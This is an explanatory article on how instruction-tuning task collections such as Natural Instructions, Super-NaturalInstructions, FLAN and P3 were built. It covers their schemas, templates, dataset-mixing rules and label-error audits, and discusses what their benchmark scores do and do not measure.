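# Natural-Instructions Task Collections: How They Are Built and What They Measure

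## What an instruction task collection is

An instruction task collection is a dataset that combines many older datasets and recasts each of them as one or more tasks with written instructions. The older datasets come from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to translate, summarize, classify and answer questions about text. In this literature, a task is a mapping from input text to output text, such as from an English sentence to its French translation or from a movie review to the word "positive" or "negative". The instruction describes the mapping in ordinary language, and instances, often thousands of them, illustrate it. Each instance is one input with its accepted output or outputs.

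Researchers began publishing these collections in 2021. The main ones are Natural Instructions, its much larger successor Super-NaturalInstructions (Super-NI), FLAN and P3. Researchers usually train a language model on most of the tasks in a collection and test it on the rest, to see whether it can do a new task from a description alone.

### Pretrained models, fine-tuning and prompts

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best-known early examples, OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The text a user enters is the prompt, and the model's output continues it.

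Before GPT-3, the standard way to get such a model to do a particular task was fine-tuning, which continues training on labeled examples of that task and so changes the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. A set that large is hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story.

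Prompting specifies the task in the text given to the model, without changing the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the input, but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt also contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, which was as many as the model's context window could hold. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still draws the same distinction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, adding examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

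The zero-shot setting is often the closest to how people give each other tasks, and it is also the hardest. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which a person could also get wrong because it doesn't specify the format or the columns. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted that GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected this was because prompts without examples look too little like pretraining text.

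Their remedy was instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that trains a pretrained model on examples from many tasks at once. Each example pairs an instruction and an input with an output, and resembles a prompt that a user might later write. The hope is that the model learns to follow instructions, including ones that were not in its training data.

### New instances and new tasks

A researcher who fine-tunes a model on one task normally tests it on labeled examples held out from training. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Natural Instructions, calls this instance-level generalization. The model M learns a mapping M(x) = y from a task's training pairs and must apply it to new inputs x of the same task. A sentiment classifier can get a perfect score on such a test and still be useless for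 translation.

Many labeled datasets come from crowdworkers, people whom researchers hire online for small jobs and who learn each job from a written description. Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning from Task Descriptions* that researchers drop this description once the data is labeled and train the model on the pairs alone, although the description holds everything a person needs to do the task.

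Task-level generalization puts the description back. Each task t has an instruction I_t and a set of pairs (x, y). The researcher divides the tasks into two groups with no member in common, T_seen and T_unseen, and trains the model on the instructions and pairs of T_seen. At test time the model receives the instruction of a task from the other group together with one of its inputs, and should return the right output:

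M(I_t, x) = y, for the pairs (x, y) of a task t in T_unseen

The model has not been trained on any pair from that task. The instruction may contain a few worked examples, so the test can be zero-shot or few-shot. The model receives the instruction followed by the input as a single string of text and writes the output. Performance in this setting is commonly called cross-task generalization.

Two tasks from Natural Instructions show the difference between learning to answer questions and learning to follow instructions. Suppose the training tasks include one built from Winogrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, where the instruction is to answer with one of two objects mentioned in the question. For the input "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because _ is too large", the output is "trophy". The held-out tasks include one built from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset,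 where the instruction is to identify the type of a question's answer, which can be a span of the passage, a number or a date. One input is a report of an American football game with the question "How many field goals did Kris Brown kick?", and the right output is "Number". A model that had only learned in training to answer questions would reply with a count of field goals, which is wrong only because of the instruction.

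How new a held-out task is to a model depends on which related tasks are excluded from training. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, use the same formula and count a task as unseen if none of its instances entered training. That definition alone would let a model train on one natural language inference dataset and be tested on another. However, their test set consists of 12 selected categories of task, and they drop any training task that shares a source dataset with a test task. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a dataset is unseen only if training included no dataset of the same type. When they tested natural language inference, they also excluded paraphrase datasets because the two types of task are so similar.

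Neither rule covers pretraining, so "held out" in these experiments means held out of instruction tuning. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), who used P3 to train a model named T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, observe that many web pages consist only of trivia questions and their answers. A model trained on those pages has had direct practice at answering questions from memory, even if its instruction tuning left that task out. They checked the pretraining text for leaked test data, but this check finds copies of test items and can't show that the model never encountered the task in any form.

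Weller and colleagues argued that a test of task-level generalization should count tasks. They set a threshold for each task, such as 90% accuracy, and report the share of unseen tasks on which the model reaches it. Natural Instructions and Super-NI instead report an aggregate ROUGE-L score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that an output and a reference answer share in the same order. An average of 50 could come from scoring about 50 on every task, or from scoring 100 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

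### Where the idea came from

Multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks together, dates from the 1990s. It needs a shared format, because a translation and a sentiment label are different kinds of output. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) turned ten tasks into questions about a text, such as "What is the translation from English to German?" With a suitable order of training, a single network did about as well as ten separate ones. They also expected that stating tasks in natural language would let a model generalize to completely new tasks through related descriptions, which is the idea behind the later collections. Most multi-task systems could not generalize this way. If they marked the task at all, they often used a short code that carried almost no information about what to do, so the model could not have inferred a new task from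 its code.

Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, focused only on question answering and made more progress. They trained one model on eight datasets in four formats: copying an answer from a passage, writing an answer freely, choosing among options, and answering yes or no. The format was not labeled, so the model had to infer it from the question. The model also performed well on 12 datasets it was not trained on, but their formats were familiar, which made them a smaller step from the training data than a new task would be.

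Two papers from late 2020 took the larger step, with poor results. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, instructions adapted from those that crowdworkers had followed to build three well-known datasets. Without further training, the model followed the instructions 0.2% of the time on one dataset, 0.4% on another and 4.2% on the third, even though graders ignored irrelevant text before and after an answer. It succeeded 2% of the time on tasks such as writing the fourth word of a sentence. The instructions for one dataset ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions, but 49% of the model's outputs contained one. Efrat and Levy had requested access to GPT-3 but had not yet received it, so they tested only a model that was small even by that year's standards.

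Weller and colleagues built a dataset, ZEST, in which every task is a question that applies to about twenty passages. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (Ye and Ren, 2021) illustrates the design. A training task might be "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?", with twenty paragraphs on different parks and twenty answers, and a test task might ask whether a park has fish that live in caves. The best model that Weller and colleagues tried, based on Google's T5, scored 12%, against an estimated 42% for people. The model did have training tasks to learn from, but every description was a single question about a passage. The collections of 2021 also used some tasks for training and others for testing, but their tasks went far beyond questions about a passage.

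### The collections and their two uses

Natural Instructions (April 2021) has 61 tasks, which Mishra and colleagues derived from instructions other researchers wrote for crowdworkers. FLAN (September 2021) is a Google collection of 62 datasets, each with ten short templates. A template is a sentence pattern with slots that are filled from a dataset row. P3, the Public Pool of Prompts (October 2021), has 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, gathered through an open call to researchers. Super-NI (April 2022) has 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, each with a full written definition. The Flan 2022 collection combines FLAN, P3 and Super-NI with reasoning, dialogue and programming data, for 1,836 tasks in total. Longpre, Hou and colleagues analyze it in *The Flan Collection* (2023).

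These totals rely on different definitions of a task, as Longpre and colleagues warn. Natural Instructions gets 61 tasks from nine named datasets and a few miscellaneous sources because it counts each step in making a dataset, such as writing a question or inventing a wrong answer, as a separate task. Sanh and colleagues use "task" to mean a broad ability and count 12 tasks across the 62 datasets in their experiments. A collection with a higher task count may cover more kinds of work or may only divide the same work more finely.

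People use a collection both as training data and as a test, and they can easily mistake evidence about one use for evidence about the other. A collection is good training data if models trained on it get better at tasks outside it. It is a good test if a high score reliably indicates that a model can follow instructions it has not seen before. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts Natural Instructions and Super-NI, says the project's goal is to provide a benchmark for generalization to unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues present Super-NI as both training data and a test.

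In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) use Super-NI only as training data and test their models on other benchmarks. They turned 31 of its tasks into 25,000 questions with checkable answers, then trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each output that matched the answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of problems that a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved within eight attempts rose from 52.4% to 81.5%. This is evidence that the data is useful for training, but it doesn't establish what a score on Super-NI itself would mean.

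*SkillSmith* (2026) tests on ten Super-NI tasks held out of training and describes most of the collection's tasks as arguably trivial for contemporary base models. If that is right, the test is now much less useful for distinguishing strong models, though a small model can still learn from the same tasks.

A third paper, *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026), trains models on 15 Super-NI tasks and evaluates them on other instances of the same tasks. Its results are also Super-NI scores, but they measure instance-level generalization, the older kind. Whether a Super-NI score indicates instruction following depends on which tasks the model trained on.

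## Collections with full task definitions: Natural Instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions

The meaning of a Super-NI score also depends on who wrote the tasks and where the answers came from. The collection follows the design of Natural Instructions, whose makers adapted existing instructions for crowdworkers. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) describe this process in *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS*, an earlier version of their paper on cross-task generalization.

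QASC, one of the source datasets, illustrates the process. It has 9,980 multiple-choice questions about grade-school science, each with eight options, according to the dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Answering a question requires combining two facts. An example in *QASC* (2019) asks what people can harness uneven heating of air for, and the two facts are that uneven heating of air produces wind and that wind can produce electricity. Crowdworkers wrote all the questions in several steps, and the published data includes the two facts behind each question.

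### Splitting a crowdsourcing job into tasks

Mishra and colleagues chose well-known datasets that crowdworkers had built, leaving out those whose workers had to look at pictures or listen to audio. They contacted the datasets' creators and worked from the crowdsourcing templates, the pages of instructions and examples that workers had seen. These templates are unrelated to the short templates of FLAN and P3.

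Most of these pages lead a worker through a series of steps. Efrat and Levy had given such instructions to a model unchanged, with poor results. Mishra and colleagues instead split each job into minimal tasks, hoping that a single step would be easier for a model to follow. For example, the workers who built Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, wrote a question about a paragraph and then its answer. That job became one task of writing a question from the paragraph and another of producing the answer from the paragraph and question.

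QASC had more steps and produced more tasks:

| Task | What to write | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 036 | A topic word that leads from a given fact to a related one | Minimal text modification |
| 037 | A related fact | Minimal text modification |
| 038 | One fact that combines the two | Minimal text modification |
| 039 | A word that the two facts share | Verification |
| 040 | A question based on the combined fact | Question generation |
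| 041 | The answer to the question | Answer generation |
| 042 | A wrong answer option | Incorrect answer generation |

In the example above, "wind" would be a correct output for task 039. An overview in the paper shows six QASC tasks, but the full list has these seven. Only task 041 resembles the test QASC was built for, while the other six come from steps in creating the dataset. The categories are also rather loose, since writing a new fact isn't really a minimal modification of an old one.

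### The first schema

The original instructions varied widely. DROP's makers warned workers that an AI program was running in the background and that they couldn't submit a question if the program gave the same answer they did. Quoref's makers used a single line to explain how to write a question, while those of CosmosQA, another reading-comprehension dataset, described several features of a good question. Mishra and colleagues therefore rewrote all the instructions to fit one schema. The table shows its fields, filled in for a task from MC-TACO, a dataset about common-sense knowledge of time.

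| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the task and the skill | Writing questions about the duration of events |
| Prompt | Gives a one-line command | Ask a question about event duration, based on the sentence |
| Definition | Describes the task in full | Write a question that depends on knowing how long events usually last |
| Emphasis and caution | Highlights points that workers must not miss | The question need not have a single correct answer |
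| Things to avoid | Rules out unwanted outputs | Questions whose answer appears in the text |
| Positive example | Pairs an input with a good output | "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired" → "How long did Jack play basketball?" |
| Negative example | Pairs an input with a bad output | "He spent two hours on his homework" → "How long did he do his homework?" |
| Reason | Explains why an example is good or bad | The sentence already contains the answer |
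| Suggestion | Explains how to repair a bad example | (blank) |

One author rewrote the instructions and another checked them. They cut repetition, which helps human workers but takes up space in a model's limited input. This reduced the average length from about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 950. The authors also wrote many of the missing parts themselves, because QASC's instructions had no negative examples and only Quoref's gave a reason for every example.

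GPT-3 performed much better with the new version. On the first QASC task, its ROUGE-L score rose from 3.7 with the original instructions to 51.3 with the rewritten ones, without their negative examples. The comparison changed the length, wording and number of steps together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the schema. A later section covers experiments that vary one element at a time.

### Recovering the instances

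The published dataset contains the inputs and correct outputs for a task such as 041, but for the earlier steps Mishra and colleagues had to extract the workers' raw annotations, which each dataset's makers had stored in their own format. This extraction took between half an hour and 24 hours per task and was the main bottleneck.

The other steps were more predictable. Finding a dataset and contacting its authors took 20 to 30 minutes, and reading the instructions and filling in the schema took up to an hour. Polishing the wording took two to three hours, writing missing examples and explanations took one to two hours, and a final inspection took up to two hours. Mishra and colleagues put the total at 6 to 34 hours per task, though they give 5 to 34 in a footnote.

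The resulting collection has 61 tasks and 193,000 instances. A limit of 6,500 instances per task kept a few large datasets from dominating. The paper's abstract reports about 600,000 instances, but 61 tasks under this limit could have at most 396,500. The collection has 16 tasks of writing answers, 13 of writing questions, 12 of classification, 10 of modifying a text, 8 of writing wrong answers and 2 of verification. MC-TACO supplied 19 of the 61 tasks. It covers five kinds of question about time, and each kind became separate tasks for writing questions, right answers and wrong answers.

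To check the instructions, Mishra and colleagues asked people who had not worked on the collection to answer 240 instances, 20 from each of 12 tasks. More than 96% of their answers were correct. This is good evidence that people can do those tasks from the written instructions, but the check covered only a fifth of the tasks in the collection.

### Scaling up with volunteers

At 5 to 34 hours per task, a collection of 1,616 tasks would take between 8,000 and 55,000 hours. Wang and colleagues made Super-NI feasible by simplifying the schema and asking other researchers to contribute. The Allen Institute for AI describes this as a deliberate trade-off, since the second collection was meant to study the effect of scale.

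The new schema consists of a definition, positive examples and negative examples. The definition includes the content of the old "things to avoid" and "emphasis and caution" fields. The schema omits the title and prompt because they mostly repeated the definition. Each example has a short explanation, but there is no longer a field for suggested repairs.

Contributors could draw on three kinds of source:

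- public NLP datasets;
- intermediate annotations from crowdsourcing, as in Natural Instructions;
- synthetic tasks that a person can explain in a few sentences, such as comparing two numbers or finding the longest palindrome in a string.

For the first two, Wang and colleagues encouraged contributors to reuse the instructions used to create the original data, when available. Some contributors had none to reuse, so the person who submitted a task, rather than the dataset's creators, may have written its Super-NI definition.

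Each task is a file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Contributors submitted these files to a public GitHub repository as pull requests, which are proposals to change the shared files. The project's rules, a copy of which is hosted on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, required each file to list its contributors, source, task category, subject domains and languages, followed by the definition, examples and instances. The limit of 6,500 instances still applied. Contributors had to label a task "synthetic" if they had invented it without any source.

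The repository opened in June 2021 with the 61 original tasks. A public call for contributions went out in September, and by mid-October the repository held more than 1,500 tasks. The 88 contributors included students at Arizona State University, who took part as a class project. The average is about 18 tasks per contributor.

An automatic test first checked that each submitted file had the right fields, that no instance appeared twice and that no output label heavily outnumbered the others. One or two other contributors then reviewed whether an average speaker of the language could do the task from the instruction alone. Most submissions needed four to six rounds of comments and changes over several days.

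Tasks in English went through a third check. Three crowdworkers read each instruction, rated its definition on a scale from "pretty good" to "confusing", reported typos and unclear phrases, and tried the task on some inputs. An author then revised the instruction. Wang and colleagues had trouble finding reliable crowdworkers in other languages, so the 576 non-English tasks, more than a third of the collection, never had this check.

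The finished collection has 76 types of task in 55 languages and 33 subject domains. The average task has 3,106 instances, 2.8 positive examples and 2.4 negative examples. TensorFlow lists 5,040,134 instances in the released data. Definitions average 56.6 words, compared with 134.4 in Natural Instructions, 24.8 in P3's templates and 8.2 in FLAN's.

### One task as a record

The QASC tasks kept their old numbers in Super-NI. Task 039 moved from "verification" to a new, more accurate category, "overlap extraction". The shortened record below comes from *task039 qasc find overlapping words*, a copy on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face.

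| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a word that overlaps between two sentences. The match need not be exact, so "survival" and "survive" count. Little words such as "the" and "of" don't count. |
| Positive example | Two sentences; output: "sunlight" |
| Negative example 1 | "soil is formed by rocks eroding" and "rain can help form soil"; output: "soil, form, formed" |
| Negative example 2 | A sentence about measuring a triangular object with a protractor, and "a prism has a triangular shape"; output: "a, triangular" |
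| Input of one instance | A sentence about animals that move to another area when their habitat can't support them, and "koala's will move to another area if impacted by fire" |
| Accepted outputs | "another"; "area"; "move" |

The first negative example seems to be wrong because it repeats a word in two forms. The second breaks the rule about little words, because "a" is one of them. QASC's own instructions had no negative examples, so someone must have written these for the collection.

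Small details of an instruction can also affect a model's score. The definition first calls for one overlapping word but later refers to "words", and all three accepted outputs are single words. A model that answers "another, area, move" lists every important word the sentences share, but it earns only partial ROUGE-L credit because its answer doesn't exactly match any of the references. This matters for test scores because task 039 is one of only two overlap-extraction tasks in Super-NI's test set.

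### What full definitions add

Full definitions help mainly by making failures easier to interpret. A model that gets a task wrong after reading a one-line template may lack the ability, or the template may not have specified what the researchers wanted. If people can do the task from the same full definition the model receives, poor specification becomes a much less likely explanation. The check of 240 instances provides direct evidence that people can do this for some of the original tasks. The evidence for Super-NI is weaker, because Wang and colleagues used reviewers and crowdworkers to improve the wording, which doesn't measure how often people get the answers right.

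Full definitions also specify the output format. In the DROP question-answering task, the definition limits each phrase copied from the passage to five words and requires dates in the form "11 Jan 1992". The corresponding P3 prompt is a casual request for help finding the answer. Scoring by comparison with a stored answer is fairer when the instructions specify the form. Super-NI's contributors were sometimes very strict about format. In one task that requires a choice between A and B, a negative example has the output "(A)", which is wrong only because of the parentheses.

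Splitting dataset-building jobs into steps also yields tasks that researchers rarely publish as separate datasets, such as combining two facts, deciding what type of answer a question needs, or spotting inappropriate passages. People already do these things while building datasets, so Mishra and colleagues could turn them into tasks with little extra annotation.

### What the collections inherit

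The original instructions were written to collect data, and some of their rules make little sense for a model. For example, CosmosQA's makers wanted a varied dataset that was hard to guess, so they instructed workers writing answers to vary their language from one question to the next and to prefer uncommon answers. Natural Instructions keeps both rules. A model receives each instance separately, without its earlier answers, so it can't follow the first rule. If it follows the second, it may get a lower ROUGE-L score than a model that doesn't, because an uncommon answer is less likely to share words with the stored one.

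The choice of tasks reflects what NLP researchers had already worked on. The nine named datasets in Natural Instructions mostly concern reading comprehension, science questions and common-sense reasoning. Super-NI is much broader, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it leans toward English and toward certain types of task. Many of the tasks it counts are also closely related. For example, all eight word-analogy tasks in its test set come from one dataset, BARD. A later section compares this mix with what users ask models to do.

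Outputs are also short. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) sampled instances from nearly every Super-NI task for *DONKII*, a study of errors in instruction-tuning data. The inputs averaged 165 words and the outputs 6. They also examined Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses that researchers generated with an OpenAI model, where inputs averaged 15 words and outputs 44. Wang and colleagues suggest that short outputs may reflect the tasks available in the field. A high score on Super-NI is mostly evidence that a model can do tasks where the answer is a label, a phrase or a sentence, and little evidence that it can write a report.

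### Errors in the labels

The DONKII study is also the most direct audit of Super-NI's answers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the first version of each task on GitHub with the 2023 version, after peer review and later corrections. Of the 1,613 tasks they could download, 455 had at least one instance whose output had changed.

A change doesn't always mean that the earlier output was wrong, so three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, examined the differences. They first worked alone and then discussed each case. They counted a task as faulty only if they all agreed that at least 90% of its changed instances contained an error, and when unsure, they treated the old version as correct. Seventeen tasks, about 1% of those they compared, met this standard.

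Most of the errors were wrong outputs. In one task, where the model must answer "Yes" if two sentences are paraphrases, the old label was "Yes" for a pair about two different stock indexes. In a science task with options A to D, the stored answer was "1". One task had corrupted text, such as "togotothe tidepool". Such errors often affected a large share of a task's instances, as one would expect if they came from the code that converted the original data. Automatic checks can miss them. For example, if a contributor's script swaps "Yes" and "No" throughout a balanced task, the file still passes a test for label balance.

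The 1% figure is hard to turn into an error rate for the current collection. The project has since corrected these errors, so the audit partly shows that review worked. But the method finds only errors that somebody noticed and fixed. If a contributor copied a label that was already wrong in the source dataset, both versions contain the same mistake and the comparison misses it. The strict standard would also exclude a task in which, say, half the changed outputs had been wrong.

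Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether a program could find the errors. They trained a model on the data and recorded the probability it gave to each stored answer, expecting wrong answers to be less probable. They evaluated the rankings by average precision, which is high when the faulty items are near the top. For single instances, the best method reached 48.1%, compared with 34.9% for a random order. When they combined the instance scores within each task and ranked whole tasks, the best result was 69.3%. The chance level may differ between the two rankings, but the result fits the finding that many errors affect whole tasks.

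They had used a similar ranking to look for problems in P3. Among the 20 most suspicious tasks, they found empty outputs, factual errors and prompts that had lost necessary information when a program cut them to a maximum length. Label errors therefore also occur in collections without long definitions. They also report that errors in training data sometimes carry over directly into the models trained on it.

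Because the audit covered only outputs, it can't show how many mistakes the instructions contain. Some are visible in the examples printed in the two papers. In Natural Instructions, a task about changing one word in a Winogrande puzzle has the prompt of the DROP task about answer types. In Super-NI, a natural language inference task includes an example about Valero, an energy company. The first sentence mentions damage at its refinery, which handles 250,000 barrels a day, and the second states that the company produces 250,000 barrels a day. According to the explanation, the second sentence follows from the first. But the size of one refinery doesn't determine how much the company produces, so a careful reader could learn the wrong rule from this example.

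## Collections built from short templates: FLAN, P3 and their merger

FLAN and P3 use short templates written for existing datasets, rather than the instructions that crowdworkers had followed. A program applies each template to every row of its dataset, so a one-sentence template can cover hundreds of thousands of rows. The drawback is that templates usually contain much less information about a task than the definitions in Natural Instructions and Super-NI.

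### FLAN's clusters and templates

Wei and colleagues adapted existing datasets because building many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. They chose 62 publicly available datasets from TensorFlow's catalogue and sorted them into 12 clusters.

| Cluster | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 11 | Shorten a text |
| Translation | 8 | Translate a sentence |
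| Natural language inference | 7 | Decide whether one sentence follows from another |
| Reading comprehension | 5 | Answer a question about a passage |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | Choose the most plausible cause, ending or method |
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | Decide whether a text is positive or negative |
| Paraphrase detection | 4 | Decide whether two sentences mean the same |
| Structured data to text | 4 | Describe structured data in sentences |
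| Closed-book question answering | 3 | Answer a question without a passage |
| Coreference resolution | 3 | Work out which person or thing an expression refers to |
| Reading comprehension with common sense | 2 | Answer questions that need a passage and everyday knowledge |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | Solve math questions, classify questions and do other tasks |

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is partly subjective. The sorting matters because the clusters determine which datasets they leave out of training when they test a type of task.

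FLAN has ten handwritten templates for each dataset. Datasets in the same cluster don't share templates because they often differ slightly. For example, one sentiment dataset contains movie reviews and another contains Yelp reviews. During training, a program picks one of the dataset's templates at random for each example, which is meant to keep the model from relying too heavily on one wording.

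Up to three of the ten templates use input inversion, which makes a new task by swapping a dataset's inputs and outputs. The usual template for a sentiment dataset has the model identify a review's sentiment, while an inverted one has it write a review. Inversion adds variety without new labeling because the dataset already contains both the review and its label.

For classification tasks, Wei and colleagues also added an options suffix, the word "OPTIONS" followed by a list of the permitted answers, to show the model which words to use. Earlier researchers had often compared the probabilities a model gave to a few fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", and counted the most probable one as its prediction. This can go wrong when an answer can be worded in many ways. A model that divides its probability among "yes", "yeah" and "correct" may give "yes" a lower probability than "no", even though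 the positive answers are more probable in total.

### P3 and the PromptSource tool

P3 came from BigScience, a year-long open research project with more than 950 researchers. Volunteers wrote and reviewed its templates in a web tool described in *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022). The tool loads datasets from a library run by the company Hugging Face. A contributor reads about a dataset, browses some rows and writes a template in an editor, which displays the finished prompt for the current row after each save. The contributor then fills in some information about the template and writes several variations. Other contributors review the variations before these are added to the shared collection.

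The templates use Jinja2, a language that web developers use to insert data into pages. A template for natural language inference might begin "If {{premise}} is true", where the name in double braces stands for a field of the row. Three vertical bars separate the input from the answer. Contributors can also add simple conditions, such as one that skips rows the template doesn't suit. Bach and colleagues first tried writing templates as ordinary program code, but the programs were hard to interpret and analyze. Fixed rules were too limited for such varied datasets.

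The organizers recruited contributors through an open call and a hackathon. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* lists 36 contributors from 24 institutions. By January 2022, Bach and colleagues counted almost 50, from more than 25 institutions in 10 countries.

The main rules were fairly simple:

- A template must be grammatical and must make the task clear to a fluent English speaker who hasn't done it before.
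- Both the input and the answer must be in natural language, not program code.
- The answer must contain nothing extra, such as "The answer is".
- The task must not require explicit counting or numbered positions. To identify an answer in a passage, for example, the model copies the words.

The organizers otherwise encouraged variety, including creative wording and putting the parts of a row in different orders. They asked for at least five to ten templates per dataset, partly to learn whether training on varied wording makes a model less sensitive to wording later. In early experiments, templates that didn't list the valid answers tended to do worse, so the organizers encouraged contributors to list them in some templates. FLAN's suffix also lists the valid answers, in a uniform format.

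Contributors could also write templates for tasks other than a dataset's original one, such as producing a document that matches a given summary. Some datasets have several subsets, each with its own templates. Bach and colleagues report an average of 7.6 templates per subset, of which 5.6 express the original task, so about a quarter of the templates express a different one.

### One row in three templates

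A row from a natural language inference dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The row below is a shortened version of one that Wei and colleagues use as an illustration:

- Premise: A Russian cosmonaut set the record by spending 438 days in space
- Hypothesis: Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space
- Label: entailment, which means that the hypothesis follows from the premise

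The table applies three templates to it. The inverted template is from FLAN's set for ANLI, a natural language inference dataset of difficult examples.

| Template | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN, original task | A Russian cosmonaut set the record by spending 438 days in space. Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space"? OPTIONS: yes; no | yes |
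| P3, original task | If "A Russian cosmonaut set the record by spending 438 days in space" is true, is it also true that "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space"? | yes |
| FLAN, inverted | Generate a context and a hypothesis. | Context: A Russian cosmonaut set the record by spending 438 days in space. Hypothesis: Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space. |

The P3 template is stored with three possible answers, "yes", "maybe" and "no", but this wording doesn't list them for the model.

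The inverted template moves both sentences into the answer and drops the label. Its instruction doesn't specify a topic or how the two sentences should relate, so many different pairs would satisfy it. A model can still learn from the stored pair, but comparing its output with that pair would be a poor way to grade it. P3 uses templates of this kind for training but excludes them from its tests, because the results would not be comparable with published scores for the original datasets.

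### What short templates leave out

Wang and colleagues count an average of 8 words per template in FLAN and 25 in P3, compared with about 57 per full definition in Super-NI. Wei and colleagues describe FLAN's templates as similar to how one would ask a person to do the task.

Some of the examples they print have no instruction. In one from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the input is a fact about soil, the start of a sentence about a growing plant, and four options. The model has to infer from the layout that it should pick the option that best completes the sentence.

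Short templates can also hide differences between datasets. Wei and colleagues use the same question, "can we conclude that", for ANLI and for RTE, an older natural language inference dataset. RTE has two labels, so "no" covers every hypothesis that doesn't follow from the passage, including those the passage neither supports nor contradicts. ANLI has a third answer, "It's impossible to say", for those cases and uses "No" only for a contradiction. The options suffix lists the third answer but doesn't include a rule for when to use it. In ordinary English, "no" would be a reasonable reply whether the passage contradicts the hypothesis or leaves it undecided.

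The templates also don't specify how strictly the model should read a passage. One ANLI passage is about a German singer who received universally negative reviews from a talent show's jury. The question is whether people on television highly disliked him, and the stored answer is "Yes". A strict reader could object that the jury might have disliked only his singing. A longer definition could explain how much to infer from a passage, which the people who labeled the data presumably had to decide.

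Templates also produce awkward text when a row doesn't fit them. In FLAN's version of BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, one input contains the phrase "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship". The template was written for a statement, but the row contains a question. PromptSource makes such problems easier to notice because contributors can scroll through the finished prompts for many rows.

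A good template can't correct a wrong answer in the source data. Wei and colleagues' printed translation example pairs an English sentence about Nordenham, the largest town in a German district, with a German sentence about a 30-meter difference in height at Loyermoor. The error may be in the dataset or only in the printed example. If it is in the dataset, the model would learn the same wrong answer from every translation template.

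### Mixing datasets of different sizes

Once the templates are ready, researchers have to decide how often to sample each dataset. The simplest method draws examples in proportion to dataset size, but a very large dataset then makes up most of the training data. If every dataset gets an equal share instead, the model trains repeatedly on the few examples in a small dataset.

FLAN uses examples-proportional mixing with a cap. If dataset i has n_i examples and the cap is K, its share of the mixture is

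share of i = min(n_i, K) / (sum of min(n_j, K) over all datasets j)

Here min(n_i, K) is the smaller of n_i and K. FLAN's cap K is 3,000, so a dataset gets no extra weight for examples beyond that. The table shows the calculation for a mixture of three datasets.

| Examples in dataset | Share without a cap | Size after the cap | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 99.45% | 3,000 | 52.2% |
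| 2,500 | 0.50% | 2,500 | 43.5% |
| 250 | 0.05% | 250 | 4.3% |

The capped sizes add up to 5,750, so the largest dataset gets 3,000 / 5,750, or 52.2%. FLAN's actual datasets also differ widely in size. SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, has 550,152 training examples according to TensorFlow's *snli* catalogue page. RTE has 2,490 and CommitmentBank, another inference dataset, has 250, though Wei and colleagues set some of these examples aside for choosing templates.

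In every 5,750 draws from this mixture, each example in the two smaller datasets appears about once. With equal shares, each of the 250 examples in the smallest dataset would appear nearly eight times. A separate limit keeps at most 30,000 examples from any dataset. For the largest dataset, this limit determines which examples are available, while the cap of 3,000 determines how often the dataset is sampled.

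P3's creators used a much higher threshold when they trained T0. They treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. Taken literally, this would give a dataset with 600,000 examples and ten templates a size of 50,000, half that of a dataset with 100,000 examples. The rule makes more sense if it applies to each template separately, so that the ten together count as 500,000.

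### The mergers of 2022

By late 2022, researchers were combining whole collections. The table compares three of the results, using figures from Longpre and colleagues.

| Collection | What it took over | What it added | Tasks, by its makers' count | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | FLAN, P3 and Super-NI | Reasoning, dialogue and programming data; new templates; more inverted tasks | 1,836 | 15 million |
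| xP3 | P3 | Data in many languages | 71 | 81 million |
| OPT-IML Bench | FLAN, P3, Super-NI and four smaller sources | A single mixture of all these sources | 2,207 | 18 million |

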